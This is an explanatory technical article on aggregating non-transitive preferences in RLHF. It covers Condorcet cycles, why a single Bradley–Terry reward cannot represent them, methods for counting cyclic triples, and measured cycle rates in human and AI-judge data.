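# Aggregating Non-Transitive Preferences into a Single Reward Signal

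## Why a single reward cannot represent a preference cycle

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a language model to give answers that people prefer. Annotators read two answers to the same prompt and choose the better one. Developers use many such choices to fit a function that assigns each answer a single number, called a reward. They then train the language model to produce answers with high rewards.

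A majority of annotators can prefer answer A to answer B, a majority can prefer B to C, and a majority can still prefer C to A. A single reward cannot represent these non-transitive preferences, because giving each answer one number ranks the answers from worse to better, and no ranking fits a cycle. The problem is much older than language models. It belongs to social choice theory, the mathematical study of how to combine many people's preferences into one collective decision, and most of the theory's results about candidates and voters also apply to answers and annotators.

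### How judgments become a reward, and the reward a policy

*Nash Learning from Human Feedback* (Munos, Valko and colleagues, 2023) describes the preference probability P(y ≻ y') as the chance that a randomly chosen person prefers response y to response y', where both responses answer the same prompt. If everyone in the group votes, this is the share who choose y. The majority margin is P(y ≻ y') minus P(y' ≻ y), so a 70–30 split gives a margin of 0.40.

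Nobody observes these probabilities directly. Developers collect individual comparisons, often on a graded scale. For the early Claude models, annotators used an eight-point scale with no option for a tie. According to Lambert in *Lecture 8* of a course on RLHF, almost everyone then reduces each judgment to a pair, with one response chosen and one rejected. This removes the strength of the annotator's preference from the training signal.

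The step from pairs to numbers usually goes through the Bradley–Terry model, a statistical model of paired comparisons from 1952. It assumes that every response has a reward r(y) and that

P(y ≻ y') = σ(r(y) − r(y')), where σ(t) = 1 / (1 + e^(−t)).

Here σ is the logistic function. Equal rewards give each response a 50% chance of being preferred, a gap of 1 gives the higher-reward response about a 73% chance, and a gap of 2 gives it about 88%. Only the gaps affect these probabilities, so adding 5 to every reward changes nothing. This is convenient because annotators never have to say how good a response is in absolute terms. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) still lists Bradley–Terry as the most common objective for reward models. The reward model is typically a language model with a small extra layer that outputs one number at the end of the response.

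To fit the reward, developers minimise the logistic loss. Each comparison with chosen response y⁺ and rejected response y⁻ contributes

log(1 + exp(−(r(y⁺) − r(y⁻)))).

A comparison adds little to the loss when the chosen response already has a much higher reward, and a lot when the rejected response has the higher reward. Suppose 70 of 100 annotators choose A over B. The total loss is lowest when A's reward exceeds B's by log(70/30), about 0.85, and at that gap the model predicts that A is chosen with a probability of exactly 70%. The rewards can therefore fit a single pair perfectly, and a mismatch can only arise when there are three or more responses.

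Once the reward exists, it trains the policy, meaning the language model seen as a probability distribution π over responses. Liu, Long and colleagues (2025), in *Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences*, write the usual objective as

maximise, averaged over prompts: (expected reward under π) − τ · KL(π ‖ π_ref).

Here π_ref is the reference policy, the model from which training starts. KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far one distribution is from another, and the coefficient τ sets the strength of the penalty for moving away from π_ref. A small τ means strong optimisation of the reward. Practitioners tend to keep τ small, and Liu and colleagues study the limit in which it goes to zero.

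Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026), in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, use the same objective with β = 1/τ. They point out that under strong optimisation even a small gap between two rewards can shift a large amount of probability from one response to the other, so a small error in the reward can have a large effect. They also state the pipeline's underlying assumption that annotators are interchangeable and their disagreements are noise around a common truth. This assumption fails when the population's preferences form a cycle, because adding annotators then confirms the cycle instead of averaging it out.

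### How consistent people produce a cyclic majority

The classic example has three people ranking three alternatives. From best to worst, the first person ranks them A, B, C; the second, B, C, A; and the third, C, A, B. The first and third people prefer A to B, the first and second prefer B to C, and the second and third prefer C to A, so two-to-one majorities form a cycle. The Marquis de Condorcet published this "paradox of voting" in 1785, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Arrow's Theorem* (2014) recounts. The same cycle occurs in a population split equally among the three rankings, with a majority of 2/3 on each pair.

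Each person in the example has a consistent ranking. The majorities form a cycle because each consists of different people, and nobody with a ranking could hold all three majority views. Individual people may also have circular preferences. Lambert lists this among the reasons to distrust a single utility scale, and Munos and colleagues note a long research dispute about it. But the argument does not depend on it, because Liu and colleagues assume that every annotator has a strict ranking. Careful instructions and better quality control would therefore not remove this kind of cycle.

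Equal thirds are suspiciously neat, and the symmetry hides differences between methods. A less tidy group of 100 annotators is more useful. They compare three responses, A, B and C, and hold four different rankings:

| Ranking, best first | Annotators | Prefer A to B | Prefer B to C | Prefer C to A |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, B, C | 30 | 30 | 30 | 0 |
| B, C, A | 30 | 0 | 30 | 30 |
| C, A, B | 25 | 25 | 0 | 25 |
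| A, C, B | 15 | 15 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 100 | 70 | 60 | 55 |

So A beats B with 70%, B beats C with 60%, and C beats A with 55%. The majority margins are 0.40, 0.20 and 0.10. The majorities still form a cycle, but the links now differ in strength, so a method that has to break the cycle can use the margins to choose where.

A Condorcet cycle is a set of responses in which a majority prefers each response to the next, and the last to the first. A Condorcet winner is a response that beats every other response in a pairwise majority vote. There can be at most one, because two winners would each have to beat the other. The 100 annotators have no Condorcet winner, because A loses to C, B loses to A, and C loses to B.

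### When a reward can agree with every majority

Replacing the Bradley–Terry formula with another way of turning rewards into probabilities would not let a single reward represent a preference cycle. Liu and colleagues show this using a minimal requirement, under which a reward captures the preferences if r(y) > r(y') whenever a majority prefers y to y'. The rewards can be any size, and no formula has to connect them to the vote shares. They prove that, provided no pair ties at exactly 50%, such a reward exists if and only if there is no Condorcet cycle.

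No single reward can agree with every majority preference in a cycle. Suppose a majority prefers y₁ to y₂, y₂ to y₃, and so on until a majority prefers the last response to y₁. A reward that agreed with all these majorities would need r(y₁) > r(y₂) > … > r(y₁), which is impossible because r(y₁) cannot be greater than itself.

For the other direction, suppose there is no cycle, and build the reward by lining the responses up one at a time.

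1. Start with any response. Place each newcomer directly in front of the first response in the line that it beats, or at the back if it beats none.
2. Since there are no ties, everything ahead of the newcomer's place beats the newcomer. So at every stage each response beats the one directly behind it.
3. When the line is complete, take any two responses in it. If the one further back beat the one further forward, then walking down the line from the forward one to the other, and jumping back again, would trace a cycle. There are no cycles, so each response beats everything behind it.
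4. Give the responses decreasing numbers from front to back. The resulting reward agrees with every majority.

If there are no ties, every cycle contains a cycle of three, which makes the condition much easier to check. Suppose y₁ beats y₂, y₂ beats y₃, y₃ beats y₄ and y₄ beats y₁. If y₄ beats y₂, then y₂, y₃ and y₄ form a cycle. If y₂ beats y₄, then y₁, y₂ and y₄ do. In a longer cycle, we can compare y₂ with the last member in the same way. If y₂ wins, then y₁, y₂ and the last member form a cycle of three. If y₂ loses, removing y₁ leaves a shorter cycle, and repeating the comparison eventually gives a cycle of three. Checking every triple is therefore enough to tell whether any reward could agree with a complete set of majorities.

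The proviso about ties matters because ties allow a cycle of four responses in which no three form a cycle. In an example from Liu and colleagues, four annotators give the rankings y₁y₂y₃y₄, y₄y₁y₂y₃, y₃y₄y₁y₂ and y₂y₃y₄y₁. Each response beats the next by three votes to one, and y₄ beats y₁ by the same margin, but y₁ ties with y₃ and y₂ ties with y₄. A search through triples would miss this cycle. Such ties cannot occur if an odd number of annotators judge every pair.

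Any reward that gives the three responses distinct values ranks them in one of six orders, and each order contradicts at least one majority among the 100 annotators. The order A, B, C contradicts the 55% who prefer C to A. The order C, A, B contradicts the 60% who prefer B to C, and B, C, A contradicts the 70% who prefer A to B. Each of the other three orders contradicts two majorities. More data or a different loss function therefore cannot produce a reward that agrees with all three majorities.

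### A Condorcet winner can stand above a cycle

If there is no cycle, the response at the front of the line beats all the others, so a Condorcet winner exists. It is tempting to read this backwards and take a Condorcet winner as a sign that the data are free of cycles. Liu and colleagues give a table with four responses that rules this out. Each entry is the share of annotators who prefer the row to the column:

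| | y₁ | y₂ | y₃ | y₄ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| y₁ | – | 51% | 46% | 47% |
| y₂ | 49% | – | 51% | 48% |
| y₃ | 54% | 49% | – | 49% |
| y₄ | 53% | 52% | 51% | – |

Narrow majorities prefer response y₄ to each of the other three. Among those three, majorities prefer y₁ to y₂, y₂ to y₃ and y₃ to y₁. A single reward can correctly rank y₄ first, but it must contradict at least one of the majority preferences among the other three.

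How much this matters depends on the training. If optimisation leaves the policy producing only the top response, mistakes in the order of the others have no effect. With a non-negligible KL penalty, the policy keeps some probability on the lower responses, so misordering a pair changes how much probability each response in it gets.

### Wrong order and wrong probabilities

The theorem concerns only the order of the rewards. In a Bradley–Terry model, the differences between rewards must also reproduce the vote shares, which can be impossible even when the data contain no cycle.

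For a reward to match the preferences exactly under the Bradley–Terry formula, the reward gap r(y) − r(y') must equal the log-odds, log(P/(1 − P)), where P is the share who prefer y to y'. Around any three responses, the gaps cancel: (r(A) − r(B)) + (r(B) − r(C)) + (r(C) − r(A)) = 0. The log-odds must therefore also sum to zero. Dong, Yu and Poupart (2026), in *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning*, call the actual sum of the log-odds the cycle sum. In the classic paradox, where every majority is 2/3, it is 3 log 2, about 2.08. For the 100 annotators, it is 0.847 + 0.405 + 0.201, about 1.45.

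In a cycle of three, all the terms are positive, so the sum can never be zero. A Bradley–Terry reward therefore cannot match all the majority preferences in cyclic data, and it cannot match the probabilities either. With acyclic data, it may fail on the probabilities alone, as a small change to the running example shows. Suppose ten of the 25 annotators who rank C, A, B swap their first two choices and rank A, C, B. The shares for A over B and B over C stay at 70% and 60%, but now 55% prefer A to C. The cycle is gone, A is the Condorcet winner, and any reward with r(A) > r(B) > r(C) agrees with every majority.

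The cycle sum, however, is still about 1.05. A Bradley–Terry reward that reproduced the 70% and the 60% would predict that 78% prefer A to C, far above the true 55%. Replacing the logistic function with another increasing function would not help. The reward gap between A and C is larger than the gap between A and B, so any increasing function would predict that more than 70% prefer A to C.

Getting the probabilities wrong matters for two reasons. First, the training objective uses the size of the reward as well as its order. Second, the logistic loss fits probabilities, so minimising it can produce the wrong order even when a reward could match every majority. Liu and colleagues illustrate this with five annotators. Two rank the responses y₁, y₂, y₃, and three rank them y₃, y₁, y₂. Response y₃ beats each of the others three to two, so there is no cycle, and a reward in the order y₃, y₁, y₂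 would match every majority. The fitted reward instead puts y₁ first, because y₁ beats y₂ unanimously and loses to y₃ by only one vote, which gives it the best average result (its Borda score) against the other responses. A fitted reward model that contradicts a majority is therefore not, by itself, evidence of a cycle in the data.

### Would a different reward model help?

Alternatives to Bradley–Terry in use include the Plackett–Luce model, which handles rankings of more than two responses at once, energy-based models, and systems that score several qualities separately. According to *Transitivity Meets Cyclicity* (2026), all of them implicitly assume transitivity. The theorem explains why choosing among them cannot solve the problem. Any method that ends by comparing one number per response puts the responses in order, so it cannot represent a cycle.

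A larger or better-informed reward model cannot represent a cycle either, and Dong and colleagues show that it may even expose the problem. They take the classic cycle and describe each response by two yes-or-no features: (1,0) for y₁, (0,1) for y₂ and (1,1) for y₃. A reward model that uses only the first feature must give y₁ and y₃ the same reward, so it predicts a 50–50 split, although the true share preferring y₁ to y₃ is one third. A model that uses both features can distinguish all three responses, but it cannot fit the full cycle of preferences among them.

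More generally, they split the part of a reward model's loss that looks avoidable in two. One part comes from failing to distinguish responses, and a richer representation reduces it. The other comes from disagreements that no single reward can reconcile, and under mild assumptions its lower bound rises as the representation becomes richer. In experiments on synthetic data and three real datasets, their total was often lowest when the representation had an intermediate level of detail. Jester and Sushi contain people's opinions of jokes and sushi, so only the third real dataset, MT-Bench, directly concerns judgments of language-model output. The decomposition does not depend on the experiments.

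Kenneth Arrow's 1951 impossibility theorem is the general result behind this problem. With more than two alternatives, no rule for turning individual rankings into a collective one can accept every combination of rankings, always return an ordering, respect unanimous preferences, avoid a dictator, and decide each pair using only people's preferences over that pair. Majority voting on pairs satisfies the last condition, but it can produce cycles, so it doesn't always return an ordering. Liu and colleagues' theorem is narrower and more practical for someone with a dataset. Arrow's theorem shows that every rule fails some condition, while theirs identifies the data on which no reward can follow the majorities. A reward always gives an ordering, so anyone who trains on one must give up another condition. Bradley–Terry gives up the pair-by-pair condition, so whether A receives a higher reward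 than C can depend on how annotators feel about B.

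## How to check whether preference data contain cycles

Many preference datasets cannot show a cycle, even when the annotators' majority preferences are cyclic. These datasets usually have two responses and one verdict per prompt, and a cycle needs at least three responses, so searching within a prompt will never find one. A useful check therefore starts with choosing which responses to compare.

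### The comparisons a check needs

Detecting a cycle requires at least three responses to the same prompt, with judgments on all three pairs. If the 100 annotators had compared only A with B and B with C, the data would show that 70% prefer A to B and 60% prefer B to C, and a reward that ranks A above B and B above C would agree with both majorities. The data would not show that 55% prefer C to A. Evaluations that compare every response only with one fixed baseline can't reveal such cycles either, because they never compare the other responses with each other.

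Comparing every pair among n responses takes n(n − 1)/2 comparisons, which is 3 for three responses, 28 for eight and 435 for thirty.

Data with two responses per prompt can also hide a cycle that runs across prompts. Suppose annotators prefer a short answer to a detailed one on one prompt, a detailed answer to a chatty one on another, and a chatty answer to a short one on a third. No prompt contains a cycle, but a reward model that scores by style must fit all three preferences at once. Grouping the responses by style before counting could expose the conflict, but it assumes that annotators want the same style on every prompt, which may be false.

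Judging all three pairs in a triple does not always test transitivity. Jahan, Iqbal and Ray Choudhury (2026) point out in *LFQA-HP-1M*, a collection of human judgments on long answers to questions, that if B beats both A and C, the result between A and C cannot create a cycle. They class such a triple as "not testable". A cycle always starts with a chain, such as A over B and B over C. If the order of the pairs is random, a consistent judge's first two verdicts form a chain in only a third of triples. A cycle rate that counts only testable triples can therefore be up to three times as high as a rate over all triples, which matters when comparing published rates.

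### Counting cyclic triples

If there are no ties, it is enough to count cycles of three. For a complete set of comparisons there is a shortcut that needs only each response's number of wins, its Copeland score sᵢ:

cyclic triples = C(n, 3) − Σ C(sᵢ, 2),

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k items from n. In a triple without a cycle, exactly one response beats the other two. The sum counts each of these triples once, and the remaining triples are cyclic. In the running example each response wins once, so the count is 1 − 0 = 1. In the earlier table where y₄ beats three responses that form a cycle, the wins are 3, 1, 1 and 1, and the count is 4 − 3 = 1.

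Pokharel, Farabi and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs Rank?*, turn this count into a score using the coefficient of consistency, which Kendall and Smith devised to assess human judges:

ζ = 1 − (cyclic triples) / (largest possible number of cyclic triples).

The largest possible number of cyclic triples is n(n² − 1)/24 for odd n and n(n² − 4)/24 for even n. ζ is 1 when there are no cycles and 0 when there are as many as possible. With four responses the maximum is 2, so the table with y₄ has a ζ of 0.5 although only a quarter of its triples are cyclic. For large n the maximum approaches a quarter of all triples. A judge who tossed a coin for every pair would also make a quarter of triples cyclic on average, because 2 of the 8 possible outcomes for the three pairs in a triple are cyclic.

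When some pairs are missing, the count can use only triples in which all three pairs have been judged. If each pair has a 40% chance of being judged, about 6.4% of triples are complete. With thirty responses, that is about 260 of 4,060 triples, which is often enough for an estimate. The estimate is unbiased only if the choice of pairs does not depend on the results. A system that sends close pairs back for more judgments will oversample the triples most likely to be cyclic.

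Other measures give very different numbers for the same data. *ELSPR* (Yu, Liu et al., 2025) reports the share of responses that belong to a cyclic group, meaning a group in which a chain of preferences leads from any response to any other. In the table with y₄, 25% of the triples are cyclic, but 75% of the responses belong to a cyclic group. *ELSPR* also treats a verdict that changes with the order of presentation as a tie, and counts a tie as a preference in both directions. If A beats B, B beats C, and A ties with C, all three responses therefore belong to a cyclic group.

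Ties complicate the definition of non-transitivity. *TrustJudge* (2025) distinguishes circular violations from those in which A ties with B and B ties with C, but A and C do not tie. Its circular category also includes cases where A beats B, B beats C, and A ties with C. A "non-transitivity rate" may therefore include few or no strict cycles.

A low cycle count doesn't show that a judge is good, because, as Pokharel and colleagues note, a judge that followed a new random ranking on each run would never produce a cycle. They tested three small open models on ranking people for housing support and emergency care. Llama-3-8B had the most consistent verdicts within a run on all four datasets, but Qwen2.5-7B produced the most similar rankings from one run to the next.

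### Telling a cycle from sampling noise

If the 100 annotators are a sample from a larger population, their cycle might exist only in the sample. If the population were evenly split on a pair, the chance that at least 70 of 100 people would choose a given response would be below 0.0001. The chance would be 0.028 for at least 60 and 0.18 for at least 55. A cycle needs all three majorities, so the evidence for it is only as strong as the evidence for the weakest one. Here that is the 55% majority, which misses the usual 5% threshold and would need nearly 300 annotators to pass it. This test remains valid when the same people judge all three pairs, because it does not multiply the three probabilities.

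Most datasets have far fewer verdicts per pair, and single verdicts can produce cycles even when a reward fits the population's preferences perfectly. For example, if three responses have Bradley–Terry rewards of 2, 1 and 0 and a different annotator judges each pair, the three verdicts form a cycle about 13% of the time.

Under the Bradley–Terry model, however, these accidental cycles are equally likely in both directions, because the log-odds around the triple sum to zero. Comparing how often each direction occurs over many independent draws is therefore more informative than counting cycles. Three independent verdicts drawn from the 100 annotators form the cycle "A over B, B over C, C over A" with probability 0.70 × 0.60 × 0.55 = 0.231, and the reverse cycle with probability 0.30 × 0.40 × 0.45 = 0.054. The ratio is about 4.3, or e^1.45, where 1.45 is the cycle sum. If one direction remains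 more common over many draws, that rules out a Bradley–Terry reward, though not every reward.

Asking an AI judge the same questions repeatedly allows a more general test. In *LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent*, Ford, Bahk and colleagues (2026) asked six language models what a described person would pay for flights, apartments and hotel rooms, and what price change would make the person indifferent between two offers. They fitted the single set of dollar values that came closest to all the average answers and measured the remaining error. They then resampled the repeated answers to each question (a bootstrap) to estimate how much error chance alone would leave. Large inconsistencies remained, especially between the two types of question. This test is stricter than a check for cycles, because the amounts must be consistent as well as the order. The method could be applied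 to log-odds instead of dollars.

Finding no cycles in a small sample proves little. In *Disentangling and Mitigating Biases in LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation of Summaries* (2026), one AI judge produced no cycles in 117 triples, which is compatible with a true rate as high as about 2.5%. That limit assumes the triples are independent, which they usually aren't. With eight responses per prompt, each pair belongs to six triples, so one stray verdict can create several cycles. Resampling whole prompts instead of individual triples accounts for this dependence.

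When a smaller set of items is sampled at random from a larger one, its expected share of cyclic triples equals the share in the larger set, whatever produced the verdicts. Pokharel and colleagues made their smaller sets this way, so the flat share they found as the number of items n grew is not evidence against the Bradley–Terry model. They suggest it as another sign of something beyond noise because the share shrinks roughly as 1/n² in a Bradley–Terry model with evenly spaced rewards.

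### Where a cycle comes from

A cycle can come from disagreement between consistent people, circular choices by one person, a verdict that mixes several criteria, or noise and bias in an AI judge. The majority results alone are not enough to tell these causes apart.

Identifying disagreement between people requires a record of who made each judgment, and each annotator must judge all three pairs. Without that record, the vote shares still allow a partial test. For the 100 annotators, the shares in the direction of the cycle add up to 0.70 + 0.60 + 0.55 = 1.85. Any ranking agrees with exactly one or two of the statements "A over B", "B over C" and "C over A", so if every annotator has a ranking, the sum must lie between 1 and 2. A sum clearly above 2 means that some annotators had circular preferences. A sum below 2 means that disagreement alone could explain the cycle, though some annotators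 may still have had circular preferences. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025), which describes a family of reward models, lists conflicting groups of annotators among the usual origins of cycles, along with near ties and subjective tasks that have several defensible answers.

Amos Tversky's 1969 experiments are the classic evidence for circular choices by one person. Participants chose between gambles in which a slightly higher payoff came with a slightly lower chance of winning. Some went by the payoff when two gambles were close, and by the chance of winning when they were far apart. In 2011, Michel Regenwetter, Jason Dana and Clintin Davis-Stober reanalysed this kind of evidence, allowing for a person who always has a ranking but whose ranking varies between occasions. Such a person's repeated choices resemble the votes of a small electorate, and the limits of 1 and 2 apply to them too. Ford and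 colleagues' summary of the later literature is that violations of transitivity concentrate among options of nearly equal value, and that gross violations are rare once the analysis allows for noise. People with circular preferences are therefore probably a minor source of cycles in preference data. Asking annotators to rank all the responses at once would not reveal them, because a ranking cannot be circular.

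Several criteria can act like several voters. *UltraFeedback* is a dataset that rates each response on instruction following, honesty, truthfulness and helpfulness. *Beyond Bradley-Terry Models* (2024) constructs cycles from it by changing the criterion from one pair to the next, for example by comparing A with B on honesty and B with C on helpfulness. This shows how a cycle could arise but doesn't measure how often that happens. *Beyond Arrow* (2026) uses results on MMLU, a benchmark of exam questions in 57 subjects, and treats measures such as accuracy, speed and answer length as voters ranking the models. It found cycles in 51 subjects, but a subject counted if even one of the many combinations of three measures and three models produced a cycle.

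An AI judge may change criteria in a similar way without being told to. *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025) calls this "situational preference" and uses it to explain why a written rubric makes a judge more consistent. *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* (2026) models a language model's choices with several orderings instead of one. This can be tested by asking the judge for a separate verdict on each criterion. If those verdicts are transitive and the overall verdicts are not, the cycle comes from the way the judge combines the criteria.

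AI judges also have position bias, a tendency to favour a response because of its place in the prompt. Presenting every pair in both orders exposes this bias.

### How often theory predicts cycles

Three responses can be ranked in six ways, so any population of consistent annotators can be described by the share who hold each ranking. Liu and colleagues drew sets of these six shares at random, with every mixture equally likely, and found that about 6% produce a cycle. Real populations of annotators may cover only a small part of the possible mixtures, so their rate of cycles may differ.

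Their theorems concern larger numbers of responses. Under the impartial-culture assumption, each annotator independently draws a ranking, and all rankings are equally likely. With at least three annotators, the probability of at least one cycle among n responses is at least

1 − c₁e^(−c₂n),

where c₁ and c₂ are positive constants. It therefore approaches one exponentially fast.

The case of three annotators shows why. They can rank three responses in 6 × 6 × 6 = 216 combinations, and 12 of these are cyclic, a chance of 1 in 18. If we divide a larger set of responses into k separate groups of three, the groups are independent, so the chance that none of them contains a cycle is (17/18)^k. With 30 responses, the chance of a cycle is at least 43%, and with 99 it is at least 85%. The true chances are higher because the calculation ignores cycles that mix responses from different groups.

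Liu and colleagues prove a similar bound for the Luce model, which lets some responses be better than others. Each response has a positive weight, and an annotator picks a first choice with probability proportional to the weights, then picks from the remaining responses in the same way until all are ranked. If the weights stay within fixed limits, the bound has the same form, but its constants depend on those limits and on the number of annotators.

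This result is less damaging to reward models than it appears. Under the Luce model, the chance that a random annotator prefers a response with weight λ to one with weight λ' is λ/(λ + λ'). This is the Bradley–Terry formula with the logarithm of the weight as the reward, so the population has no cycle and a single reward reproduces all its preference probabilities. Under impartial culture, every pair in the population is tied. The cycles in both theorems belong to the finite panel of annotators. They are real if the goal is to capture the panel's own views, but they are sampling noise if the panel stands in for a wider public. In that case, for a fixed set of responses with unequal weights, they disappear as the panel grows. Neither theorem predicts how often a population contains groups whose conflicting rankings, like those among the 100 annotators, create a cycle that would survive in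 a larger sample.

The theorems also apply to cycles anywhere among the responses, including among poor ones that a trained policy would rarely produce. The chance that a Condorcet winner exists falls much more slowly than the chance that there are no cycles. For three annotators and n responses, it falls roughly in proportion to 1/√n.

### Cycles in human judgments

Few published figures show how often real people produce cycles of this kind. Liu and colleagues cite a 2001 study by Peter Kurrild-Klitgaard as an example of cyclic preferences among real voters. This example shows that cycles occur in practice, but not how often, so we can't use it to judge whether 6% is too high or too low.

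Cycle counts for human judgments of language-model responses are also hard to find. *LFQA-HP-1M* has 1.3 million human preferences over 300,000 questions, more than four per question, but Jahan and colleagues report cycle rates for the AI judges and not for the people. Most of the human data could not have contained a cycle anyway. The largest source, SHP-2, infers preferences from scores on Reddit and Stack Exchange. If a later comment has a higher score than an earlier one, the dataset records the later one as preferred. Each comment has one score, so the inferred preferences are always transitive.

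*Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment* (2025) needed data with pairwise comparisons and at least two independent annotators per response, and found that many open datasets offer only one of the two. A dataset with one label per pair does not even show which response the majority prefers. A simple, direct test would have the same few dozen annotators judge all six pairs of four responses, on several hundred prompts. The results would show how often majority preferences form cycles and how often individual preferences do.

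### Cycles in the verdicts of AI judges

AI judges can make thousands of comparisons cheaply, so the evidence about them is much better. In *Investigating Non-Transitivity in LLM-as-a-Judge*, Xu, Ruis and colleagues (2025) studied 20 models on AlpacaEval, a benchmark that normally compares each model's answers with those of a fixed baseline model. They had GPT-4-Turbo and GPT-3.5-Turbo judge each pair of answers in both orders and averaged the results. For four sets of three models, they then calculated the share of instructions on which the verdicts were non-transitive.

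With GPT-4-Turbo as the judge, the share was 4.0% when the models were far apart in quality and 8.5% when all three were close. With GPT-3.5-Turbo, it was between 21% and 23% in every set, close to the 25% expected from random verdicts. Position bias explains much of this. For GPT-3.5-Turbo, the order of presentation changed at least one of the three verdicts on more than 96% of instructions. GPT-4-Turbo's verdicts were sometimes non-transitive even when order made no difference, so position bias was not the only cause. Averaging over both orders, instead of using one random order, reduced GPT-4-Turbo's non-transitivity by 17% to 44%.

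When Xu and colleagues averaged the verdicts over all instructions, no three models formed a cycle, but the rankings still depended on the baseline. When they ranked the 20 models once against each possible baseline, only 20% of the models kept the same position in all 20 rankings. On average, 61% of the models held the same position in any two rankings. The win rates also did not fit a single scale. GPT-4-Turbo and GPT-4o were evenly matched, but GPT-4-Turbo beat Claude 3 Opus 72% of the time and GPT-4o beat it 68% of the time.

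Their remedy is a round-robin tournament that compares every model with every other, followed by a Bradley–Terry fit. They checked the resulting rankings against Chatbot Arena, a leaderboard based on human votes. The Spearman rank correlation with Chatbot Arena rose from 81.4% to 85.4%, and the Kendall correlation from 63.2% to 68.4%. After a correction for the judge's preference for long answers, the gains were smaller: Spearman rose from 95.0% to 96.4% and Kendall from 82.1% to 86.3%. The length correction improved the rankings far more than the tournament did. A version with fewer comparisons matches each new model against about log₂ M opponents on a leaderboard of M models, and performs almost as well.

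These 2025 results are for judges that are now old, and later studies mostly find fewer strict cycles. Gupta and Kumar (2026), in *Diagnosing LLM Judge Reliability*, had four models compare eight summaries of each of 30 documents. Brocai and Becker (2026), in *Pair Difficulty Matters*, tested six newer judges, including GPT-5.4-mini, on school texts and student essays, and counted a verdict as a tie if it changed with the order of the texts. *Disentangling and Mitigating Biases in LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation of Summaries* covers GPT-5-mini, GPT-OSS-120b, DeepSeek-V3.1 and GPT-4o-mini on summaries of news articles.

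| Study | Judges | What the percentage counts | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Xu and colleagues | GPT-4-Turbo | Non-transitive triples | 4.0–8.5% |
| Xu and colleagues | GPT-3.5-Turbo | Non-transitive triples | 21–23% |
| Yu and colleagues | Qwen2.5-Max | Responses in a cyclic group, ties included | 68% |
| Jahan and colleagues | GPT-4o, Llama-4-Scout, Gemini-2.5-flash | Cyclic triples | 4.7%, 12.2%, 15.3% |
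| Gupta and Kumar | Four models, including GPT-4o-mini | Cyclic triples, judged on coherence | 0.8–4.1% |
| Brocai and Becker | Six models, including GPT-5.4-mini | Strict cycles | 0.0% |
| *Disentangling and Mitigating Biases in LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation of Summaries* | Four models, including GPT-5-mini | Cycles among triples whose verdicts survive a change of order | 0–1.7% |

Much of the difference between these rates comes from how they are defined. If Jahan and colleagues left untestable triples out of the total, their rates over all triples would be nearer 2% to 6%. The figures in the last row are low partly because the filter tends to remove close pairs, which produce most cycles and are also the most sensitive to order. Reversing the order changed the verdict on 24% to 53% of pairs, and only 117 to 365 of the 800 triples passed the filter. Brocai and Becker's zeros also leave out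 the 4% to 29% of all triples in which A tied with B and B with C, but A beat C. A judge that follows a single scale but cannot detect small differences would produce the same pattern, so this pattern is not evidence against using a single reward.

A low average rate of cyclic triples can hide documents with many cycles. In Gupta and Kumar's data, between 33% and 67% of documents had at least one cycle, depending on the judge and the criterion. Shares this high can occur even when cycles are rare, because eight summaries form 56 triples and a 2% rate implies about one cycle per document. The worst document is more worrying. With Mistral Small as the judge, 17 of its 56 triples (30.4%) were cyclic, and the maximum for eight summaries is 20.

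Finding such cycles does not show that they harm the final ranking. When Gupta and Kumar removed them by reversing as few verdicts as possible, the rankings did not consistently move closer to human ones. Brocai and Becker found that a judge's consistency on pairs whose members differ greatly in quality predicted its agreement with human rankings well, but its overall rate of non-transitivity did not predict that agreement reliably. They had only 12 combinations of judge and dataset, too few to detect a moderate relationship.

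Yu and colleagues removed the cycles from training data. They ranked the responses in each cyclic group by number of wins, then discarded the verdicts that contradicted the ranking, about 20% of the total. A Qwen2.5-7B judge trained on the remaining data placed 50.5% of responses in cyclic groups, compared with 64.3% when trained on all the data. Its agreement with human annotators rose only from 66.5% to 67.1%. The filter suits noisy verdicts from one AI judge. But if it were applied to the majorities of the 100 annotators, each of the three responses would have one win and they would all rank equally, which would erase a 70% majority.

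## What a Bradley–Terry reward model does with a cycle

Most developers leave any cycles in the data and fit a reward anyway. The logistic loss has a minimum whether or not the preferences form a cycle, so fitting produces no warning. The reward that minimizes the loss ranks responses by their Borda scores. A response's Borda score is the probability that a random annotator prefers it to a random draw from the comparison distribution, the distribution of responses shown to annotators.

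### Why the fitted reward follows the Borda score

The result applies to an idealised reward model that can give each response any number and learns from the true vote shares instead of a sample. Let D(z) be the probability of drawing response z from the comparison distribution, and suppose each comparison pairs two independent draws. Halpern and colleagues prove the result in four steps.

1. Take one pair, y and z, and let d = r(y) − r(z). The expected loss on this pair is −P(y ≻ z) log σ(d) − (1 − P(y ≻ z)) log(1 − σ(d)). Its slope with respect to d is σ(d) − P(y ≻ z), the predicted share minus the actual share.
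2. Raising r(y) raises d in every pair that contains y. At the minimum, the slopes of these pairs must cancel once we weight them by how often each opponent appears: Σ D(z) [σ(r(y) − r(z)) − P(y ≻ z)] = 0, where the sum runs over all responses z.
3. Moving the actual shares to one side gives Borda(y) = Σ D(z) P(y ≻ z) = Σ D(z) σ(r(y) − r(z)).
4. The right-hand side is the function f(t) = Σ D(z) σ(t − r(z)), evaluated at t = r(y). This function is the same for every response and always increases with t, so a response has a higher reward exactly when it has a higher Borda score.

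The fit reproduces each response's average win rate exactly (step 3), although it may be wrong about every individual pair. If two independent draws produce the same response, the comparison counts as half a win in both the actual and the predicted average, so the two averages still match.

The proof does not assume transitive preferences. Ernst Zermelo had derived the equation in step 3 by 1929, and Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry rediscovered it in 1952, but all three derived it for data generated by a Bradley–Terry model. Halpern and colleagues credit Anderson and colleagues with stating the general result in nearly its present form in 2009. *Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) restated it for RLHF and broadened "voters" to include anything that influences a judgment but is not an input to the reward model, such as the criterion an annotator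 had in mind.

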